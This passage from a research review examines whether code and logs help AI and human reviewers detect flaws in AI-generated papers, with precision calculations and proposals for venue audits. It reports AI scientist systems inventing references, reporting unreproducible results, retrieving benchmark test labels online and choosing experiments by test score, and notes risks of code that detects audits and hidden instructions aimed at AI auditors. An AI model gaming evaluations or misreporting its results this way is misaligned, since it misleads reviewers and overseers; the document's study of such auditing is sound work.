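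The team concludes that the bias is mostly general strictness or leniency, since every group of papers got its lowest score from Codex and its highest from Kimi Code. Kimi Code also scored its own papers lower than everyone else's. However, all three agents scored their own papers slightly higher than their general strictness and the papers' average scores would predict, by about 0.6 points for Codex, 0.3 for Claude Code and 0.2 for Kimi Code.

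Leaving out the self-reviews wouldn't make the comparison fair, because Codex's papers would lose their strictest reviewer and Kimi Code's papers would lose their most lenient one.

### Does the fall follow the mismatch rate?

Codex had the fewest mismatches and the smallest fall in scores, as we'd expect if the files revealed problems that weren't visible in the papers. But Kimi Code's papers had mismatches two and a half times as often as Claude Code's, and their scores fell by the same amount. The pattern is weak evidence that mismatches lowered the scores, because there were only three agents and Codex's smaller fall depends on how it graded its own papers.

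The Stanford reviewer may already have penalized some of Kimi Code's bad work. Kimi Code's papers were the shortest and averaged 0.8 figures each, compared with 4.8 in Claude Code's. The human inspection also found that 82% of them had too little experimental evidence (for example, one small dataset where readers would expect several), compared with 41% of Codex's papers and 26% of Claude Code's. A reader can often see this weakness in the PDF.

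Review scores also don't directly measure flaw detection, which the Carnegie Mellon experiment measured with yes-or-no verdicts on one named flaw at a time. A review score combines integrity with novelty, clarity and significance. It can fall because the reviewer is strict, or stay the same because a reviewer who found a real flaw likes the idea.

With the files available, the agents rated Codex's papers highest for the integrity of results and references, and Claude Code's highest for novelty and significance. Claude Code's papers averaged slightly higher overall, at 4.60 to Codex's 4.51, even though 12 of them had mismatches, compared with two of Codex's.

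ResearchArena's data could be used to measure how well the agents detect mismatched papers. The human inspection gives a label for each paper, and the agents' reviews contain a written integrity check and a separate score for the integrity of results. Someone could count how many of the 44 mismatched papers each agent flagged and how many of the other 73 it flagged wrongly. The labels wouldn't be fully independent, since the two authors had seen the agents' reviews when they inspected the papers. Comparing these counts with PDF-only review would also require someone to run that review.

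### Larger falls on topics that need GPUs

Five of the 13 topics needed only CPUs, and the other eight needed GPUs. Each arrow below points from the PDF-only score to the score with the files.

| Papers by | CPU topics | GPU topics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.49 → 4.76 | 5.42 → 4.50 |
| Codex | 4.55 → 4.53 | 5.16 → 4.50 |
| Kimi Code | 4.12 → 3.69 | 4.32 → 3.19 |

The Stanford reviewer scored papers by Codex and Kimi Code higher on GPU topics than on CPU topics. The agents with the files scored all three authors higher on CPU topics, though the difference for Codex was only 0.03 points. On average, scores fell by 0.40 points on CPU topics and 0.90 on GPU topics. A t-test on the 13 topic averages gives a p value of about 0.02, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

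This comparison is more informative than the overall fall in scores because the same reviewers scored both kinds of topic, so their general strictness cancels out. The team suggests that agents can write polished papers in familiar GPU fields such as computer vision, but that the experiments are harder to run correctly and reviewers can see the problems in the files.

The inspection results support this only in part. Papers on GPU topics more often had too little evidence. But Codex departed from its experiment plans more on CPU topics (33%) than on GPU topics (13%), even though the drop in its scores was almost entirely on GPU topics. The topics also differ in other ways. For example, the required online searches may find more similar papers on a crowded subject like computer vision, which would lower the novelty score.

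### How good is the PDF-only reviewer?

The Cornell team also tested the Stanford reviewer on 200 human-written ICLR papers. Human reviewers had given the accepted papers an average of 6.54 and the rejected ones 5.02, a gap of 1.52 points. The Stanford reviewer gave them 5.59 and 5.34, a gap of 0.25.

The difference between 1.52 and 0.25 exaggerates the weakness. ICLR based its decisions partly on the human scores, so those scores were bound to separate accepted papers from rejected ones. A formula fitted to noisy human scores usually gives predictions that cluster around the average, but those predictions can still rank papers correctly.

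It's fairer to compare the gap with the spread of the scores. The Stanford reviewer's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.67 within each group, so the gap is 0.37 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one about 60% of the time, versus 50% by chance. Jiang and Ng report 75% in their test on 147 submissions, and 84% for a single human score. The two teams used different samples, which may explain some of the difference.

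Other models also show a smaller gap than human reviewers do. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a GPT model's gap on ICLR 2026 papers was 0.87 points, about half the human gap, while Llama and Qwen models showed almost none.

The written reviews distinguish the generated papers from rejected human papers more clearly than the scores do. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, higher than the 5.34 for rejected human papers. But the Cornell team also read the Stanford reviewer's comments and labeled each review as favoring acceptance or rejection. The reviews favored acceptance for 52% of the rejected human papers, compared with 41% of Claude Code's, 13% of Codex's and 5% of Kimi Code's. So the generated papers looked better partly because they were judged by average score, and a reader of the PDF-only reviews could have corrected for this without any files.

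### Were the automated reviewers too generous?

The Cornell team says that both automated reviews were more generous to the generated papers than human reviewers would be. One reason is that the automated reviews gave credit for honestly reporting negative results, which the team says human reviewers would not count as a strength. However, the study reports no human scores for the 117 papers, so the size of the difference is unknown.

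On human-written papers, the Stanford reviewer gave slightly lower scores overall than human reviewers did. Its average was 5.42 when weighted by ICLR's acceptance rate of about 32%, compared with a human average of 5.51. It overrated the weaker papers and underrated the better ones.

*FARS* reports the missing human scores, but for a different set of generated papers. The Stanford reviewer, a model working from the PDFs, gave 165 of them an average score of 5.00. Human volunteers who had the code, logs and raw outputs gave the 140 they reviewed an average of 3.23. This drop of almost 1.8 points is twice the largest one in ResearchArena, but it can't be attributed to the files alone because the reviewers also changed from a model to people.

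Confirmed integrity violations explain little of the gap in scores. The published rates imply that the 47 reviews reporting a violation gave an average score of about 2.0. The other 235 averaged about 3.40, only slightly above the 3.17 average for all reviews and still 1.6 points below the Stanford reviewer's. The files may have exposed other weaknesses, but 93% of the reviews criticized the experiments, often for using too few datasets, which reviewers can usually see from the paper alone.

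Human reviewers were more generous by another measure. They gave 11.4% of the papers an average score of 6 or more, the acceptance threshold, compared with 1.8% for the Stanford reviewer. Human scores vary more, and 14 of the 16 papers that reached 6 had only one reviewer.

### Scores and audits in other studies

An earlier study, *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), had papers based on experiments by Claude Code assessed by a model that had the code and by people who relied mainly on the paper. The model gave an average of 3.73 out of 10 for soundness, and the people gave 4.42. The model found that the results in eight of the ten tasks rested on synthetic or placeholder data.

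The human reviewers noticed some of the same problems without reading the code. One objected that the paper reported a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should score about 0.5. Overall, the judge's scores differed from a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' scores differed from each other, so a gap of 0.69 points is weak evidence that access to the files affected the scores.

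In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) had five AI scientist systems, including their own ScientistOne, write 15 papers each. An automated reviewer called ScholarPeer scored the papers. A separate audit reran the submitted code, looked up the references and compared each method section with the code.

| System | Review score (1–10) | Reported result reproduced | Method matches code | Invented references |
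|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchClaw | 1.9 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 196 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 2.5 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 0 of 159 |
| DeepScientist | 2.5 | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 42 of 201 |
| AI-Researcher | 3.4 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 | 21 of 222 |
| ScientistOne | 4.5 | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 337 |

The AI Scientist-v2 and DeepScientist both have a review score of 2.5. The AI Scientist-v2 invented no references but often reported results that didn't reproduce. DeepScientist's results nearly always reproduced, though a fifth of its references were invented. Someone who saw only the score couldn't tell which problem to look for.

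Still, systems whose methods matched their code more often also got higher review scores. Meng and colleagues advise against including The AI Scientist-v2 in comparisons of methods and code, because the way they adapted it to the tasks left extra code in its submissions. Leaving it out doesn't change the order, however. They say rejected papers often contradicted their own data. One claimed "sub-millisecond latency" while its results table gave 7.9 milliseconds, an error that a reviewer can catch from the PDF.

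## How far do these gains carry over to real audits?

If one paper in ten had a given flaw, the error rates in Luo and colleagues' preprint imply that more than three-quarters of the flags from an audit with code and logs would be wrong. Half the projects in their experiment were flawed, and the prompt told the auditor which flaw to look for. A journal or conference doesn't have such a high share of flawed papers, doesn't know in advance which flaw to look for, and gets only the files that authors send.

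### When most papers are sound

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 AI-generated papers, 100 of them with the flaw. With the code and logs, the auditor had a true positive rate of 78.3% and a false positive rate of 30.0%. It would therefore flag about 78 of the 100 flawed papers and 270 of the 900 sound ones:

precision = 78.3 / (78.3 + 270.0) = 22.5%

With the paper alone, the two rates were 47.0% and 44.3%:

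precision = 47.0 / (47.0 + 398.7) = 10.5%

Picking papers at random would give 10%. The table repeats the calculation for prevalences of 30% and 50%. The FARS reviewers recorded an integrity violation in close to 30% of papers, and 50% was the prevalence in the experiment.

| Papers with the flaw | Precision, paper alone | Precision, with code and logs | Flawed share of unflagged papers, paper alone | Flawed share of unflagged papers, with code and logs |
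|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | 22.5% | 9.6% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 31.3% | 52.8% | 29.0% | 11.7% |
| 50% | 51.5% | 72.3% | 48.8% | 23.7% |

If 10% of papers have the flaw, a pass from the audit with code and logs is more reliable than a flag. Only 3.3% of the papers it passes have the flaw. But someone would have to check the 348 papers it flags, and it would still miss 22 flawed papers.

A flag multiplies the odds that a paper is flawed by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. That ratio is 2.6 with the code and logs and 1.06 without them. At 10% prevalence the odds start at 1 to 9, and a flag from an audit with the code and logs raises them to 2.6 to 9, or the 22.5% probability above. The multiplier doesn't depend on prevalence, so it applies to any venue whose papers are about as hard to judge as those in the experiment.

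The journal version's auditor did better. With artifacts, its true-positive rate was about 79% and its false-positive rate about 16%, as estimated earlier from the published accuracy and F1 score. At 10% prevalence, those rates give a precision of about 35%, or nearly two wrong flags for every right one.

A real audit would also look for several flaws at once. If false positives in the preprint's four audits were independent, about 77% of papers with none of the four flaws would get at least one flag. Even if the false positives overlapped as much as possible, 42% of these papers would be flagged, which is the false positive rate for benchmark selection alone.

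Nobody knows how common these flaws are, and the rate probably varies a lot with the task. None of the 40 label-flipping runs leaked test data, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, but those systems had no answers to find online. On public benchmarks, by contrast, DiscoveryAgent downloaded protein test data, and Queen and colleagues found that the rival system Kosmos had retrieved benchmark labels and scores from the internet. They excluded Kosmos from the protein comparison. Post-hoc selection could be far more common, since both systems in the Carnegie Mellon study let test scores influence which experiment they report.

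### Knowing what to look for

The Carnegie Mellon prompts named the flaw, and the DiscoveryAgent model auditors had a list of claims to check, which is easier than the open-ended review the human participants did. Both arms of each experiment received the same hints, so the hints alone can't explain the difference between the arms.

Hints can make the measured gain from seeing the code larger, though. If a planted flaw leaves the paper unchanged, no hint can help an auditor who sees only the paper, but a hint to check how the data were split helps an auditor with thousands of lines of code a great deal. Without the hint, the auditor with the code would probably find less while the one with only the paper stayed at chance, so the measured gain would shrink.

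*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* suggests how strongly a hint can affect an audit. In one experiment, a model audited short programs written by another model. When one added sentence told it to find what the visible tests did not cover, the share of defective programs it flagged rose by 30.9 percentage points. Luo and colleagues got almost the same rise in the true positive rate by adding code and logs. However, the hint also raised the share of correct programs flagged, by 20.7 points, whereas the code and logs lowered the false positive rate by 14.3 points.

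In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) removed nearly all of the searching from the auditor's task. They used language models to reconstruct experiment proposals from published machine-learning papers and then to plant one methodological flaw in a copy of each. A typical proposal is about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changes 2% of the text. The auditor compares the two versions twice, once in each order, and picks the sounder one each time.

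The best models chose correctly in both orders about 78% to 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. That understates their general ability, because the team had removed the pairs that some models found easy. Human checkers also judged only about 86% of the pairs valid, so some apparent mistakes may be faults in the benchmark. Still, the models often chose wrong even though the flaw was one of only a handful of differences between two short texts. This suggests that an auditor with a hint about where to look may still not recognize the problem there.

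The order of the two versions also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66% of single presentations, but it chose correctly in both orders for only 43% of pairs. When it was right in only one order, its explanation correctly identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, so it had usually recognized the flaw in one order but preferred the flawed design in the other. Some models favored flawed designs because they looked more specific or more conventional, which is worrying if those models are to audit fluent machine-written papers.

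### Flaws that the files don't reveal

In both the Carnegie Mellon and the DiscoveryAgent experiments, the files contained the evidence needed to catch a planted error. Neither tested an auditor on files that were incomplete or that repeated the paper's error.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* tested records that agree with a false report. It started with 74 correct scientific programs and built a small package of a run log, a results file and a report around each. In 49 faulty packages the files disagreed with one another, and in the other 25 the same wrong number appeared in all three.

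An automatic check that traces each reported number to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent packages and none of the 25 consistent ones. A model auditor flagged 23 of those 25 consistent packages, usually by working out the right answer from the code. In one case, it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. This works for a short formula, but no auditor can calculate by hand what a neural network should score after hours of training. For most AI-generated machine-learning papers, the equivalent check would be to rerun the experiment.

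Incomplete records are common in ordinary submissions. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) used AI agents to check 133 tables and figures from 36 papers by human authors accepted at the STAI-X conference. The agents failed to generate the result for 85 of the 133 items, and a full reproduction needed more time or resources than the audit allowed for 68 of the 133. Human reviewers approved 20 requests to authors for a repair or an explanation, 14 of which concerned missing code.

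If relevant files are missing, an auditor who must answer yes or no has to guess, just as with the paper alone. An author could also delete the logs of unsuccessful runs and submit a record that looks complete. Researchers could test both situations with the existing datasets by removing the files that reveal the flaw from some projects and irrelevant files from others. They would need to let the auditor also answer "cannot tell", and would count how often it wrongly cleared a project instead of giving that answer.

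### More files, more work

Code and logs give an auditor more information, but also more to do. An auditor who spends longer on a project may catch more problems for that reason alone.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, show how large that effect could be. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent astrophysics and machine learning preprints, then had twelve AI reviewers read them. The preprints were ordinary research papers, not the output of AI scientist systems. The errors ranged from small numerical slips to conclusions that contradicted the cited source.

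Two of the twelve were the coding agent Claude Code with the same model, tools and access to online papers. They differed only in their prompts. One prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the other gave detailed instructions for checking mathematics, numbers, citations and general problems.

| Errors detected by Claude Code | One-sentence prompt | Detailed prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
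| Astrophysics papers | 28.8% | 61.0% | 32.2 points |
| Machine-learning papers | 34.4% | 73.3% | 38.9 points |

On the astrophysics papers, the agent with the short prompt only read the PDF and replied. With the detailed prompt, it typically took nine turns, and it wrote and ran 21 multi-line Python scripts across the whole set to check results. Both gains are larger than the 31-point rise in true positives that Luo and colleagues measured, even though the agent received no additional files. The detailed prompt also listed the kinds of error to check, so this comparison can't separate the effect of more effort from the effect of the hints.

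If the planted flaws left the papers unchanged, effort can't explain the Carnegie Mellon gain on those flaws, but it could explain part of the gain on natural flaws. Effort might also matter in the DiscoveryAgent experiment, since some altered claims may contradict the rest of the report.

Giving an auditor access to files also doesn't guarantee that it will use them. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, even with the detailed prompt. Skepthical, a review system built by Zubeldia and colleagues, has to retrieve them, and it caught 46.7% of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers, compared with 26.7% for Claude Code. Skepthical had no such advantage on the machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature well. In the Carnegie Mellon experiment the files were part of the prompt, whereas an agent working through a large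 archive chooses which files to open and may leave some unopened.

Authors' descriptions of their files can also change where an auditor looks. At STAI-X, authors filled in a checklist that named the script behind each result and stated what it could reproduce. Dong and colleagues later repeated the audit on 39 results from ten papers, three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The agents asked for author action in 68 of 117 assessments with the completed checklists and 84 of 117 with the blank ones.

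Thirteen results drew fewer requests with the completed checklist, three drew more and 23 drew the same number. A sign test on the 16 that differed gives a p value of about 0.02, though results from the same paper aren't independent. The experiment also doesn't show which condition was more accurate, because nobody established which requests were justified. A checklist that explains why a dataset is missing prevents a pointless complaint, but it can also lead the agent to overlook a real problem.

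In at least one case, a checklist narrowed what the agents checked. It said that a table came from saved results, and all three agents that read it went to those results and didn't rerun the experiments. One of the agents with a blank checklist traced the numbers further back and found that the code for generating the data used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

Each of these audits also took up to an hour and used an average of 25 million tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes), even with a limit of 30 minutes per result. Repeated audits with the same checklists varied somewhat, marking 22, 25 and 21 of the 39 results as needing action.

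### False alarms on correct scientific code

An auditor who reads code can misjudge sound code, and newer models still do. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* measured this on SciCode, a benchmark in which scientists split research problems into steps and wrote numerical tests for each step. A Claude model wrote code for single steps, not whole papers. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, then audited 81 programs that failed the tests and 150 that passed. It read each program eight times, and a program counted as flagged if the model raised a serious objection in any reading.

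| Audit | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Precision if 10% are defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task describes the whole problem, eight readings | 87.7% | 68.7% | 12% |
| Task describes the single step, eight readings | 72.8% | 36.0% | 18% |
| Task describes the single step, one reading | 61.7% | 19.8% | 26% |

The programs were identical in all three rows. With the first task description, some correct code drew the objection that a single step didn't solve the whole problem, which it was never meant to do. Rewriting the description nearly halved the false alarms. The last column applies the earlier prevalence calculation to these rates. By that calculation, reading each program eight times instead of once made a flag less trustworthy.

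A venue could easily make the same mistake. If its audit prompt describes what a complete research project should contain, the auditor may object to every submission that shares only part of its pipeline.

Some of the false alarms in the Carnegie Mellon study may have been correct. The study counted a program as correct if it passed the tests, but an independent expert review has found SciCode tasks whose instructions contradict their own tests. In the experiment with reports and logs, the auditor flagged 12 of the 74 supposedly clean packages, and a reading of all 12 flags found that eight identified real defects accidentally introduced when the packages were built.

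Zubeldia and colleagues report much lower figures. For most systems, their judges found fewer than 10% of the flags on clean papers to be false. These figures aren't comparable with the false positive rates above, which are shares of sound papers rather than of flags. The judges also counted a flag as correct if it pointed to a real problem already in the paper. Mathematical objections were the least reliable. The judges rejected 30% of them on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers.

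### A stronger experiment

A better comparison would give the same auditor the same papers under five conditions:

| Files supplied with the paper | What the condition measures |
|---|---|
| None | What the text reveals |
| Code | The gain from code alone |
| Logs | The gain from logs alone |
| Code and logs | The combined gain, including any overlap |
| Irrelevant files of similar length | The effect of having more to read |

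The irrelevant files need careful selection. Code from another project would contradict the paper, and the auditor might flag the contradiction. Installation logs or the source code of standard software libraries would add bulk without adding evidence for or against the paper.

Every condition would have the same limits on time, tokens and tool use, and the researchers would record which files the auditor opened. Equal limits could still be unfair, because an auditor with only a PDF may finish early while one with 20,000 lines of code runs out of time. Running the comparison with both tight and loose limits would show whether the gain depends on having enough time to read everything.

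In half of the audits, researchers could name the flaw for the auditor, as Luo and colleagues did, and in the other half they could ask only for a list of serious problems. Comparing the two halves would show how much of the gain depends on the hint. Open-ended audits are harder to score because an auditor may find real flaws that nobody planted, so experts would have to check every finding, including those on papers labeled sound.

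The flaws should come from AI scientist systems, not from an experimenter's edits, but then it is hard to know which papers have them. If experts label the papers by reading the code and logs, they will miss any flaw that doesn't show in those files, and the comparison will favor auditors who have the same files. Rerunning the papers' experiments gives partly independent evidence, as does the label-flipping method.

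Generating enough papers would now cost far less than having experts label them. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* puts the cost of its 117 papers at about $9 each, so 1,000 would cost around $9,000. At a prevalence of 10%, about 100 of those would be flawed.

Researchers who can't do that could label a smaller, balanced set and calculate precision for other prevalences, as above. This works for a model that starts each audit in a new session, as long as the sound papers are typical of what a venue receives. It's less reliable for human auditors, who may stop looking carefully after 50 sound papers in a row.

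The analysis should compare verdicts on the same paper with and without its files. If access to the files corrected a wrong verdict on 25% of projects and made a correct verdict wrong on 10%, McNemar's test would have an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point gain with only about 120 independent projects. If several projects share a research run, the analysis can resample whole runs, much as Zubeldia and colleagues resampled whole papers to keep errors from the same paper together.

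### Should venues require the code and logs?

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every AI-generated paper and actively audit them. The strongest argument for this is that some flaws leave no sign in the paper, so a venue that collects only papers can't detect them, whoever does the reviewing. This argument holds regardless of how accurate Luo and colleagues' auditor was. Their experiments also showed that a cheap 2025 model could already use some of the evidence missing from the papers.

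Requiring the files is easier to justify than acting on an automatic verdict about them. Storing them costs little, and it lets someone investigate later if doubts arise. Rejecting papers because a model flagged them would be unfair at the measured error rates, since most flags would be wrong at a prevalence of 10%. The experience at STAI-X suggests that flags are better used to prompt requests to authors, with a human approving each request before it is sent. All ten teams that received a request there updated their code, and reviewers eventually closed all 20 requests. In one case, an agent had reported code missing, but a reviewer found it in another part of the submission.

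The requirement would also need to define a complete record. An auditor's success may depend on how well a system organizes its trace, as the DiscoveryAgent comparison suggests. *The Last Human-Written Paper* proposes software that records research decisions during the work, which would make it harder to leave out failed attempts afterward. If the rule covered only papers declared as AI-generated, some authors would have a reason not to declare theirs.

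Chen's June 2026 proposal goes further with code-first peer review, in which the venue runs the code and generates the reports that reviewers read. Authors would submit code, data, experiment scripts and a short manifest listing each claim with the script and metric that support it. They could correct the code or manifest but not edit the generated text.

In the proposal's invented example, authors claim that a network scheduler reduces delays, preserves throughput and works in real 5G networks. The venue's runs support the first claim, but only for synthetic traffic. They only partly support the second, because a baseline run failed, and they don't support the third, because the authors submitted no test on real networks.

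Under the Luo recommendation, authors could still edit their logs before submitting them. Running the code at the venue solves this problem because the venue produces its own logs. A new run would expose many invented results but not post-hoc selection, so to catch both, a venue would also need the original logs, which the proposal doesn't require.

The manifest carries the same risk as the STAI-X checklist. It lists which script supports each claim, so the auditor may miss problems elsewhere in the code. A venue could reduce this risk by auditing a random sample of papers without showing the auditor the manifest.

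Chen lists other dangers, including code that detects when a venue is running it, hidden instructions aimed at the AI auditor, false accusations and experiments too expensive to repeat. Chen suggests safeguards such as isolated execution, human review of flags, a right of appeal and reduced versions of large experiments. None of the comparisons tested an author trying to deceive the auditor, so nobody knows how well these safeguards would work.

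Under the proposal, a venue would begin with a checklist and a manifest, then add its own reproducibility report, and only later make the generated package the main thing reviewers read. The existing evidence supports collecting the files and trying out the reports, but there is almost no evidence on whether reviewers would judge papers better from a generated package.

Chen also outlines a trial that could answer that question. It would compare ordinary review of the manuscript, review with the code but no AI help, review of a paper written with AI assistance under the authors' control, and review of the generated package. Comparing just the first two would separate the benefit of access to the code from the benefit of an AI assistant, which the DiscoveryAgent study of human reviewers combined.
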